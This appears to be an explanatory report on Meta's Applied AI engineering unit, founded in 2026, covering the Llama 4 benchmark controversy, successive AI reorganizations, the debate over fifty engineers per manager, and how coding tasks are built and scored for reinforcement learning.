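# Meta's Applied AI engineering organization

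## Meta's AI organization before March 2026

Applied AI (AAI) is an engineering organization inside Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta created it in March 2026 and put Maher Saba, a longtime engineering executive, in charge. Its job is to supply tools, tasks, data and evaluations to Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that trains the company's largest AI models, called Muse since April 2026. Meta put software engineers on this work partly because of how developers train models, and partly because of what happened to its own models in 2025.

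### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text, often with images and audio, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the network wrongly predicts what comes next. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Meta pretrained Llama 4, the family of models it released in April 2025, on more than 30 trillion tokens (words, pieces of words and their equivalents in images and video), according to its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The result of pretraining is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and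 the world. But it has only learned to continue a text, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

Post-training trains the base model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, for example, the model tries many times and an automatic test scores each attempt. Where no automatic check exists, as with the tone of a letter, the score can be based on people's preferences.

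Pretraining mostly takes computing power and raw data, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as needing only moderate computing power but a lot of labor, though artificially generated data has begun to reduce the labor required. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, and less from making models larger.

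Post-training requires people to keep finding harder problems for the model, as Meta's work on Llama 4 shows. Meta's engineers found that too much fine-tuning on easy examples made the model worse at exploring during reinforcement learning, so they used older Llama models to judge the difficulty of the examples and removed more than half. For Behemoth, the largest model in the family, they removed 95%. During reinforcement learning, they kept re-sorting the problems as the model improved, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. If every attempt at a problem gets the same score, the algorithm has no basis for favoring one attempt over another, so a model needs harder problems as it improves.

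Many of the harder ones are now tasks for agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out a task over many steps, with much less human help than a chatbot needs. To check whether the training has worked, developers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks they keep out of training. Test questions are hard to keep out of training data, and a model can do well on a narrow test but badly at a real job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this second problem the "evaluation gap". Meta had a more embarrassing version of it in April 2025.

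### Llama 4 and the May split

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025, and let anyone download the weights. It also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that was still in training. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength, much like chess ratings.

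The score of 1417 belonged to a different version of Maverick from the one that people could download. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and The Verge found in the fine print that Meta had optimized this version "for conversationality", according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Within days, LMArena's operators wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat it, according to AI News. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants".

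In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in a single month before the release. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to overstate its model's performance, even if all the variants are equally good, because each score includes some random error and the highest is usually too high. The researchers found that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from private testing. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the ranking. The count does not show how much of Maverick's score of 1417 came from picking the best variant and how much from tuning it for chat.

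Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, conceded in January 2026, as he was leaving the company, that "results were fudged a little bit." He told the Financial Times, in an interview summarized by The Decoder, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative-AI organization. LeCun was not a neutral witness. He had long doubted that large language models could lead to human-level AI, he was leaving to found a startup, and he belonged to Meta's research lab, not to the Llama team. But his remark about the different models agrees with what LMArena had already established, and the rest of his account, if roughly right, would help explain what Zuckerberg did over the following months.

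The first change came in May 2025, when chief product officer Chris Cox told staff in a memo that Meta would divide its AI work between two teams. A products team under Connor Hayes would be responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in the company's apps. A unit called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Foundations, under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, would be responsible for the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, which was based on the memo, described the aim as faster product releases. Nobody lost their job, and the research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations.

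### Scale AI and Alexandr Wang

On June 12, 2025, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the shares had no voting rights and that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow Wang.

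Scale sells human labor for improving AI systems. Wang was 19 when he founded the company with Lucy Guo in 2016, and he dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) recounts that Scale's early workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs so that self-driving cars could learn to recognize them. General Motors and Toyota were customers. Scale's workers later helped language model developers refine their training data and test the resulting models, and the company said it served the developers of every leading language model, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It also won contracts to supply AI tools to the Pentagon.

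Meta had bought nearly half of Scale, one of its suppliers. A Meta spokesperson said that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models". Scale stayed independent and kept Wang on its board. Wang's experience was in building a business that turns people's work into training data. The researchers Zuckerberg hired around him brought most of the experience in training leading models.

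### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg founded MSL on June 30, 2025, in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). The division included the teams building the Llama models, the AI product teams, FAIR and a new lab for the next generation of models. Its purpose was "personal superintelligence for everyone", where superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined to lead MSL with him and run AI products and applied research.

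The memo also introduced 11 recruits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By Zuckerberg's descriptions, at least five had worked on post-training, reinforcement learning or synthetic data, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. Meta needed the help because it had not yet released a model that reasons at length before answering, as its main rivals had, and it had repeatedly delayed Behemoth. Zuckerberg wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". The pay Meta offered became famous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though he was losing staff to Meta and had his own reasons to say so. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, wrote of packages above that sum, typically spread over several years.

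Seven weeks later Wang reorganized the division again. Bloomberg's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) dates the memo to August 19, and Business Insider published its text. It set up four groups:

| Group | Led by | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Research, now meant to feed TBD Lab's training runs |
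| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting models and research into Meta's consumer products |
| MSL Infrastructure | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel | Chips, data centers and other systems for AI work |

Friedman's group is separate from the later Applied AI, though the two are easy to confuse. None of the four groups had the stated job of producing training data, though TBD Lab could hardly have trained a model without people doing that work, and Meta still had Scale.

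The new structure put Wang clearly in charge. Friedman, whom Zuckerberg had presented as a co-leader, now reported to Wang. Accounts differ about Zhao, by then MSL's chief scientist. Goldman lists him among the group leaders under Wang, while Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, noted that he was the only senior figure the memo did not place under Wang. Meta dissolved the three-month-old AGI Foundations and moved its members to the product, infrastructure and research groups; it did not list TBD Lab as a destination. Glover also cites a New York Times report that the new team was abandoning Behemoth to start over, and a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had frozen hiring in the division except where Wang personally approved it. By Glover's count, this was the fourth overhaul in less than six months. Outside observers disagreed about whether so many changes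 were a sign of panic or normal after such a burst of hiring.

On October 22 Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. The cuts fell on FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, while TBD Lab lost nobody and kept recruiting. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) notes that TBD Lab included many of the highly paid recent hires. In a memo seen by Bloomberg and Axios, Wang wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would be "more load-bearing". Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* reports that the company had come to see its older AI groups as bureaucratic, and that Zuckerberg had worried for months that they were not producing breakthroughs. Meta encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs in the company and expected most of them to find one, so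 the number who left Meta was probably well below 600.

LeCun told colleagues in November 2025 that he planned to leave Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). Meta still planned to increase its capital spending, which was $72 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In January it forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, attributing the increase to MSL and its core business.

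### Reality Labs, Bosworth and Saba

Applied AI's leaders came from Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's Quest virtual-reality headsets, Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses, and their software. The division was also responsible for the metaverse, the shared virtual world after which Zuckerberg renamed the company in 2021. Andrew "Boz" Bosworth established Reality Labs in 2017 and still ran it at the start of 2026, while also serving as Meta's chief technology officer. He had joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer. *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, his official Meta biography, credits him with building the original News Feed and with leading engineering and product work in the advertising business while its yearly revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion.

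Vishal Shah, who had run Reality Labs' metaverse group, moved to MSL in November 2025 to work on AI products under Friedman, according to a Bosworth memo reported in Android Central's *Meta Horizon OS gets top-level firepower to combat Android XR*. In January 2026 Bosworth began cutting more than 1,000 of about 15,000 jobs at Reality Labs. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026), the plan was to move resources from virtual reality to AI wearables and phone features.

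Saba was a vice president in this division in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. He grew up in Damascus, came to the United States at 17 speaking no English, studied electrical engineering at Purdue University and, by his own account, spent 25 years on operating systems before moving to consumer products. He joined Facebook in November 2013. In an interview that Meta (2022) published, he recalled that the video engineering team had five engineers when he took it over and 150 people six months later. He went on to launch Facebook Live, then the company's audio and video calling. VentureBeat's *Maher Saba* also credits him with launching Facebook Watch and Messenger Rooms. Neither account mentions any work on training AI models. His record was in building large engineering teams quickly, outside the organization that Wang now ran.

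## March 2026: the founding memo and fifty people per manager

Saba announced Applied AI to Meta's staff in an internal memo in early March 2026. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo and reported on it on Tuesday, March 3, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Creates New AI Unit to Accelerate Model Development*. Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) also dates the announcement to March, so it must have come between March 1 and March 3. Business Insider published its own report, and most other accounts repeat the Journal's or Business Insider's reporting.

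Some of the repetition was careless. CIO Insider's *Meta Forms New AI Engineering Team* (2026) reworded one of Saba's sentences but kept the quotation marks. Jungco (2026), in *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*, attributes a description of the unit to remarks Saba made to the Journal, though CIO Insider attributes it to the memo. But the accounts agree on who would run the unit, where it would sit in the company and what it would do.

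Saba would report to Bosworth, his longtime boss. The unit would work closely with MSL without belonging to it, so the engineers who made the data and the researchers who trained models on it would have different bosses. Wang could ask Saba's staff for data but could not order them to make it. The two sides may also have had different priorities. NDTV cites a New York Times report that Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Bosworth and Cox wanted products that people would use, built with data from Facebook and Instagram.

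This led to speculation that Meta was reducing Wang's role. Unnamed sources at Meta denied this to NDTV and said the new organization was meant to strengthen the company's work on superintelligence. They would probably have said so even if the speculation were true, but the public parts of the memo describe extra help for Wang's division and take no work away from it.

Saba asked for volunteers. Joining remained voluntary for about five weeks, until Meta began choosing people itself in April.

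### Two teams and a data engine

In the memo, Saba wrote that the unit would build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster." A data engine is a repeating process in which people find something a model does badly, make data to address it, retrain the model and test it again. For example, if a coding agent often fails on bugs that involve two programs, engineers write many such problems and MSL trains the model on them. An evaluation then shows whether the model has improved, and the engineers move on to its next weakness.

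Saba divided this work between two teams. One would build interfaces and tools, and the other would carry out tasks, generate data and supply evaluations to the teams that train the models. The second team needs a lot of people because somebody has to think of each problem, solve it or check a solution, and decide how to score it. The first team's tools determine how long that work takes, so a tool that halves the time needed to check a problem would help everyone on the second team.

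According to Reuters, Saba said in March that the unit's end goal was for agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products and infrastructure, while employees monitored them. Applied AI's engineers would therefore be improving a model that Meta hoped would take over much of engineers' work. The plan also let Meta try out new agents on its own software and see where they failed.

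### Why Saba thought Meta had an opening

"Building great models isn't just about researchers and compute," Saba wrote. It also took "real-world data, feedback, and evals" (evaluations). According to Briefly's *Meta is forming a new AI engineering org for its superintelligence push*, an extract of the Business Insider report, he cited recent gains from reinforcement learning and post-training as evidence that Meta could speed up if it invested more aggressively in this area.

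The first half of the argument is sound because post-training depends heavily on human labor. Meta had spent 2025 paying for famous researchers and chips, so data was a reasonable place to look for the next bottleneck.

The second half needs another premise, because Meta's rivals had seen the same gains and could invest in the same methods. The opening was an advantage only if Meta could do this work better or on a larger scale. Meta had more than 78,800 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), though many of them were not engineers. Its engineers knew how large software systems break in practice, and that knowledge is hard to buy.

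On the other hand, Meta could already buy this kind of labor from Scale AI. Highly paid software engineers are an expensive way to make training data unless they write much better problems than a contractor would. The memo's general point about data doesn't settle whether they would, and in March 2026 the engineers had not yet produced any problems to judge.

### Where the number fifty came from

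The plan drew the most attention for the number of people it put under each manager. LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026) attributes the figure of 50 to the memo seen by the Journal. Jungco writes that Business Insider got it from employees familiar with the plan, and both accounts may be right.

Several outlets left out the words "up to" when they reported the figure of 50 people per manager. The Decoder and Briefly both give 50 as the maximum, but LeadDev wrote that the unit would have one manager for every 50 individual contributors, Meta's term for employees who manage nobody. If 50 was the maximum, the average would have been lower.

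Even as a maximum, fifty people per manager was extraordinary. The number of people who report directly to a manager is called the span of control. According to Harter's *Span of Control*, a Gallup report, the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. A minority of very large teams raises this average. The median is about six, two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten direct reports, and 13% have 25 or more. The usual upper limit is 25, according to Zillman (2026) in the Fortune article *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*.

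### The case for very large teams

Meta had already flattened its organization in 2023, which Zuckerberg made the company's "Year of Efficiency". Fortune (2023) described this as a response to weaker digital advertising, new competitors and the cost of risky investments. On the results call in January 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "elevating individual contributors, and flattening teams", and that one very talented person could now complete some projects that used to take a big team.

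The traditional argument for a flat organization is that it can act faster. When a question has to pass through three managers, each one adds delay and may distort it. With fewer levels, the person who decides is closer to the person who knows the details. Employees may also take more responsibility for their work when they are supervised less closely. Having fewer managers saves money on salaries too, though Meta preferred to describe the benefit as having more people building things.

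Software engineering suits this arrangement better than most work. André Spicer, a professor of organizational behavior and executive dean of Bayes Business School in London, told Zillman that flat structures work best among experts, such as engineers and academics, who coordinate with their peers and follow the norms of a profession. Many senior engineers also direct technical work without managing anyone, so a team of 50 may have several people who can tell a newcomer what to do.

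The work Saba had in mind was probably also easier to divide than ordinary software development. Fifty engineers who each write separate problems for a model need much less coordination than fifty who build one product and must constantly adjust to each other's changes. A program can also check part of what the problem writers produce.

The newer argument relies on AI, which can schedule meetings, summarize progress and draft performance reviews, all tasks that take up a manager's week. Reuters reports that some teams in Reality Labs, Saba's own division, had already become "AI native", with fewer managers, who tracked large teams through AI-generated performance reports. On the January call, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the output of the heaviest users of AI coding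 tools had risen 80% in a year. But these figures don't show that engineers needed less management, and someone who finishes projects faster may need decisions from a manager more often.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) found that companies reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. It used the online résumés of seven million employees to estimate the number of layers in more than 3,100 public American companies. The average was ten. Flatter companies also came through the shock of COVID-19 better, which suggests that they could adapt faster.

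The same study found that companies with more layers of management had higher administrative costs, but they also had better operating performance, kept their employees longer and promoted more people from within. Ewens and Giroud conclude that companies balance the benefits of layers against their costs. These are correlations, and successful companies may be able to afford more managers. The study also measured the number of layers in whole companies, not the size of individual teams.

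### What fifty means in hours and managers

Applied AI later grew to about 6,500 people. At that size it would have needed 130 first-line managers with 50 people each, or 325 with 20 each. A manager who spends all of a 40-hour week managing has 48 minutes for each of 50 people, or two hours for each of 20.

In Gallup's survey, 97% of managers had work of their own besides managing, and spent a median of 40% of their time on it. The last column of the table subtracts that 40%.

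| People per manager | First-line managers for 6,500 people | Weekly time per person, managing only | Weekly time per person, with 40% of the week on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 929 | 5 hours 43 minutes | 3 hours 26 minutes |
| 12 | 542 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 20 | 325 | 2 hours | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 25 | 260 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 50 | 130 | 48 minutes | 29 minutes |

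These minutes have to cover everything a manager does, including hiring, planning, meetings with other teams and reports to superiors. They are also averages, so if one employee's serious problem takes a full day, the other 49 get about 39 minutes each that week.

Harter recommends a meaningful conversation with every employee each week and says 15 to 30 minutes is enough. That takes five to ten hours a week for 20 people and 12.5 to 25 hours for 50. A manager with the typical amount of other work has only 24 hours a week left for managing, so with 50 people, 15-minute conversations would take more than half of that time and 30-minute conversations would not fit.

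Meta stood to save little by going as far as 50 people per manager. Compared with teams of 20, teams of 50 free 195 managers for other work, or 3% of a unit of 6,500. Both sizes need three levels of management: 130 first-line managers, three managers above them and Saba with teams of 50, or 325, 17 and Saba with teams of 20. Teams of seven would need five levels and nearly 1,100 managers. So most of the gain in speed from having fewer levels comes well before a team reaches 50.

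### How far AI can stretch a manager

The case for 50 therefore depends on whether AI can reduce the time each employee needs. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, offers a simple way to think about this. Farach, an economist at Microsoft, assumes that every employee takes up a certain share of a manager's time. AI can shrink the routine part of that share, such as keeping track of progress. Another part remains, because some decisions are important, hard to reverse and still need a person. In its simplest form, with identical managers, the model is

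c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c is the share of a manager's time that one employee takes up, and c₀ is that share before AI. K is the amount of AI the company has for coordinating work, γ is how well this AI cuts routine work, and f is the part of c that AI can't remove. The largest team one manager can handle is 1/c. As K grows, c falls toward f, so the largest team grows toward a limit of 1/f. If f is zero, there is no limit.

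Suppose that each employee takes two hours of a manager's 40-hour week, so the manager can handle 20 people, and that one of those two hours goes to decisions AI can't make. If AI halves the other, routine hour, the manager can handle 26 people. If AI cuts it by nine-tenths, the manager can handle 36, and if AI eliminates it, 40. A manager could handle 50 people only if the decisions AI can't make took less than 48 minutes per person each week.

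Farach's model is purely theoretical, and he assumes that this human part exists without having measured it in any company. But the model does show what Meta was betting on. Some decisions in Applied AI may well have become simple to automate, since engineers can find out whether a problem is too easy by letting an AI model attempt it. It is much harder to automate decisions about whom to promote or which of two quarreling engineers is right.

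History also gives some reason for doubt. Companies that put computers in their offices in the 1980s and 1990s removed many middle managers, Spicer told Zillman, but hired managers again as they became more complex. By his account, there are now far more managers than in the 1980s.

### What management researchers and practitioners objected to

Spicer said of the plan, "It's going to end in tragedy." He expected savings at first, but thought that managers would later be swamped, might burn out, and would overlook junior employees. Many others would lack direction, he predicted, while the loudest people and the "problem cases" took up the managers' attention.

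Spicer also doubted that teams of 50 would stay flat. He said research puts the right team size at around seven people per manager, and that large groups tend to split into smaller ones whether or not the company wants them to. Informal leaders then appear. That may work well if they are good at leading, but nobody has appointed them or given them authority, and colleagues who disagree with them have no obvious place to appeal. The shoe retailer Zappos went further than Meta in 2015, when it abolished job titles and managers. It later brought managers back to refocus employees on customers.

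James Stanier, a chief technology officer at the veterinary software company Nordhealth, was less pessimistic. He told LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, that at 50 to one "the manager can no longer be the communication hub". If every question has to go through one person, that person delays everybody. Stanier would give each piece of work a named owner who can make decisions about it, and have people write things down so that information isn't confined to meetings. He thinks the manager should work in detail on the two or three most important matters and leave the rest alone.

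This is sensible advice, but it works better for technical decisions than for personal ones. An engineer who owns a project can decide how to build it, but not their own pay or promotion. A manager who looks closely at three matters will know little about most of the 50 people whose work they have to judge. AI-generated performance reports might fill that gap, but they might also mislead a manager who knows nothing else about the person.

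Setting priorities would have been particularly difficult at Applied AI. MSL trained the models, so it was in the best position to see which weaknesses mattered most. Someone had to turn that knowledge into work for thousands of engineers in a different organization, and change the plan whenever a new model version had different weaknesses. An engineer who misunderstood the priorities could spend weeks on problems the model had already learned to solve.

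The other common worry is about careers. Lichtenberg writes in *The megamanager era* (2026), a second Fortune article to discuss Meta's ratio, that coaching and mentoring suffer first when managers have too many people. Having fewer managers also means there are fewer management jobs to be promoted into. Lichtenberg cites a Gartner survey in which 75% of human resources leaders believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities.

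Lichtenberg also talked to Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of AI at MIT. Thompson distinguishes between automating the expert part of a job and automating the chores around it. If software takes over a manager's paperwork, the manager can spend more time on coaching and difficult decisions, and everyone may be better off. But if the company uses the time saved to give the same manager four times as many people, that time is no longer available for more coaching.

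### Studies of wide spans

Most research on very large teams comes from hospitals and schools, where managers commonly have 30 or more direct reports. One of the larger recent studies, *School principals’ span of control and its cross-sectional associations* (Persson, Leo and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 2,045 Swedish principals and assistant principals, who managed 31.7 employees on average. It divided them into four groups by staff size. Those in the lowest group managed up to 22 people, and those in the highest managed 40 to 100.

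Principals with no more than 22 employees less often felt torn between administration, developing the school and their staff. They also felt the demands of their role less often and less often had to absorb their employees' frustrations. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), they averaged 3.36 for feeling torn, compared with 3.67 for principals with 40 or more employees. These figures account for differences in job title, type of school, experience and ownership.

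The differences were small, and on some questions there were none. About 10% of the principals with the smallest staffs showed severe signs of stress, compared with 9% of those with the largest. Persson and colleagues collected their data once, in autumn 2018, so principals who could not cope with a large staff may already have quit. Only 23% of the people they invited responded. The survey covered managers' own work, so it can't show whether their employees were getting enough feedback.

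Persson and colleagues describe a Danish hospital study in which job satisfaction was highest where a manager had 30 to 40 people, and lower in smaller and larger groups. In another hospital study, by Cathcart and colleagues, employee engagement dropped noticeably once a group grew beyond 15 people and again at 40. The findings conflict for teams of 20 or 35, but a team of 50 falls in a lower-scoring range in both studies.

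*Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings*, a review of 21 articles, found that medication errors and hospital infections were more common where nurse managers had more people under them. The evidence on nurses' own satisfaction was inconclusive. *Communication Skills and Transformational Leadership Style of First-Line Nurse Managers* cites a study by Gittell in which groups averaging 34 people per manager performed worse than groups averaging nine.

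It is unclear how much of this applies to software engineers. A nurse's mistake can harm a patient within minutes, whereas an engineer can usually discard a bad training problem before anyone uses it. Engineers also leave a written record of most of their work, which makes it easier to follow from a distance. But a ward or a school has routines that long predate its current manager, while Applied AI was a new organization whose staff were learning an unfamiliar job. People new to a job usually need more guidance than they will later.

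Gallup's research suggests that team size may matter less than what managers do. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, compared with one in four of the rest. This held for teams of every size. Harter also reports that talented managers can stay engaged with 25 or more people, though even they have a limit if they work remotely. Gallup sells tools for choosing and training managers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Engaged employees may also remember conversations with their manager more favorably.

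Even if Harter is right, a manager with 50 people needs time to give all that feedback. Gallup's own figures suggest that few managers could give it every week without giving up most of their other work. Meta could have tested the ratio on a few teams first. A unit of volunteers would have been a good place to test it, because people who choose a job tend to need less supervision. Engineers who had no choice about joining soon outnumbered the volunteers. By June Meta had set a limit on direct reports, and in September it began to bring managers back.

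## How engineers' work becomes training data

Meta's researchers had used the term "data engine" three years before Saba's memo, in *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023). It referred to the process of making training data for SAM, a model that outlines objects in photographs. Training SAM required an enormous number of masks, each marking the pixels that belong to one object. The internet has plenty of photographs but few masks, so the researchers had people and the model make them together.

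At first, professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM proposed a mask, and the annotators corrected it. They made 4.3 million masks this way, and the researchers retrained SAM six times along the way. As the model improved, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14, and the average number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44. In the next stage, SAM masked the objects it detected with high confidence, and annotators added the ones it had missed. They made another 5.9 million masks, and the researchers retrained the model five more times. The average time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder to mask.

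People had worked on increasingly hard cases in the earlier stages, but in the last stage SAM generated masks without human help. The researchers prompted it with a 32-by-32 grid of points on each of 11 million images and kept only the masks that passed automatic checks for confidence and stability. This produced 1.1 billion masks, about a hundred times as many as people had helped to make.

The second stage took about 56,000 hours of annotation, at 34 seconds per mask. Three thousand engineers working 40-hour weeks put in more than twice as many hours in a week. But a good coding problem can take days to make, and someone also has to write the program that scores the answers.

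### What Applied AI's engineers make

Meta was doing this work because its models still lacked the knowledge to outperform people at technical tasks such as coding, according to an internal announcement in April 2026. *Meta's months-old AI unit is a soul-crushing gulag* describes the announcement, citing a Business Insider report.

Most of what outsiders know about the unit's output comes from employees and leaked memos. TechSpot, summarizing a Reuters investigation, describes the output as software-engineering problems for training AI, and reports that Meta said the data helped train a model released in July. The forecaster ddp261, in *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI*, lists coding problems, the tests that check them, and grades on code written by AI, but warns that the details come from a small number of mostly anonymous sources. Some employees told reporters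 they had to finish two tasks a week.

Accounts differ on what to call this work. The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'* (2026) describes it as data labeling and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers determine the score. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that about 3,000 engineers were making reinforcement-learning tasks full-time, and they reject the idea that this is low-level labeling.

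Both descriptions may fit a unit of about 6,500 people. Engineers who grade AI-written code supply human feedback, while those who write problems and tests supply task environments, which package a problem with the software a model needs to attempt it and a way to score the result. (Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* covers a separate program that records how employees use their computers.) Task environments take more work to produce than grades, and Meta's researchers have published detailed accounts of how they build them.

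### Building one coding task

Suppose a program for scheduling payments rejected February 29, even in leap years, until a developer fixed the bug. An engineer can take the version from just before the fix and ask a model to repair it. The developer's fix then serves as the reference solution.

The engineer first chooses a repository, which contains a program's files and their change history. For the largest public collection, described in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with about 23,000 popular Python repositories. They dropped those that had restrictive licenses or were unsuitable for training, and ended up with tasks from 5,200. The fixes came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

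The engineer then packages the repository in a container, a sealed set of software in which the program runs the same way on any computer. This is tedious because every project depends on different programs, and the installation instructions are often out of date. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes two ways Meta automated this work. An AI agent read each project's documentation and tried to get its tests running. Another system reused the build instructions that many projects keep for GitHub's machines, which developers have to keep accurate because an error makes the build fail. Together they produced more than 35,000 containers, which Meta used to train Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion weights released in September 2025.

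The instruction has to tell the model what the program should do without revealing how to fix it. The original descriptions are often unsuitable because developers tend to write them after the fix and may explain the solution. Zhao and colleagues had an AI agent write new ones, and showed it the tests as well as the fix. The tests might call a function that doesn't exist yet, and a model could hardly guess its name unless the instruction included it.

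The model can't see the tests, which are of two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken program and pass once someone has fixed it. In the payment program, one would check that the program accepts February 29, 2028. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a model that breaks something else. One might check that the program still refuses February 29, 2027, because 2027 isn't a leap year. Half of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues made have no more than two fail-to-pass tests, but the median number of pass-to-pass tests is 68.

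Before anyone uses the task, a program runs all the tests on the unchanged repository, where the fail-to-pass tests must fail and the others must pass. It also runs them with the reference solution applied, when all of them must pass. Zhao and colleagues kept only the tasks that met both conditions, then had four senior doctoral students examine a random sample of 100, of which they found 94 valid. If that sample is typical, roughly 6,000 of the collection's 100,000 tasks have a fault that the automatic check missed, though the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 3,000 to 12,000.

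The next step is to measure how hard the task is. According to Kan and colleagues, the only way is to let the model try it many times and adjust the task accordingly. For Code World Model, the FAIR team ran at least 32 attempts per task and removed tasks that the model solved more than 95% of the time. The team put tasks the model had never solved into a separate hard set and showed it the hidden tests as a hint, which raised its success rate on these tasks from zero to about 30%. Later in training, the team removed the hints. After filtering, it had 12,600 software-engineering tasks, including 5,700 in the hard set.

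Developers then train the model on the tasks and evaluate it. For evaluation, most published work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, hand-checked problems from 12 Python repositories.

Applied AI probably follows much the same steps, because any team that trains a coding agent needs working containers and reliable tests. But Meta has not disclosed how many of the unit's tasks pass such checks, how often its models solve them, or whether the engineers use Meta's private code. Using private code would matter a great deal, because private repositories contain problems that competitors can't collect from GitHub.

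### Learning from eight attempts

For each task, Code World Model made eight attempts. In a single attempt it could take up to 128 turns, in which it read files, ran commands, edited code and tested its changes. The team used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. In the original version of GRPO, the comparison is

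Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Aᵢ is the advantage of one attempt, rᵢ is that attempt's score, μ is the group's mean score, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's scores vary.

Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

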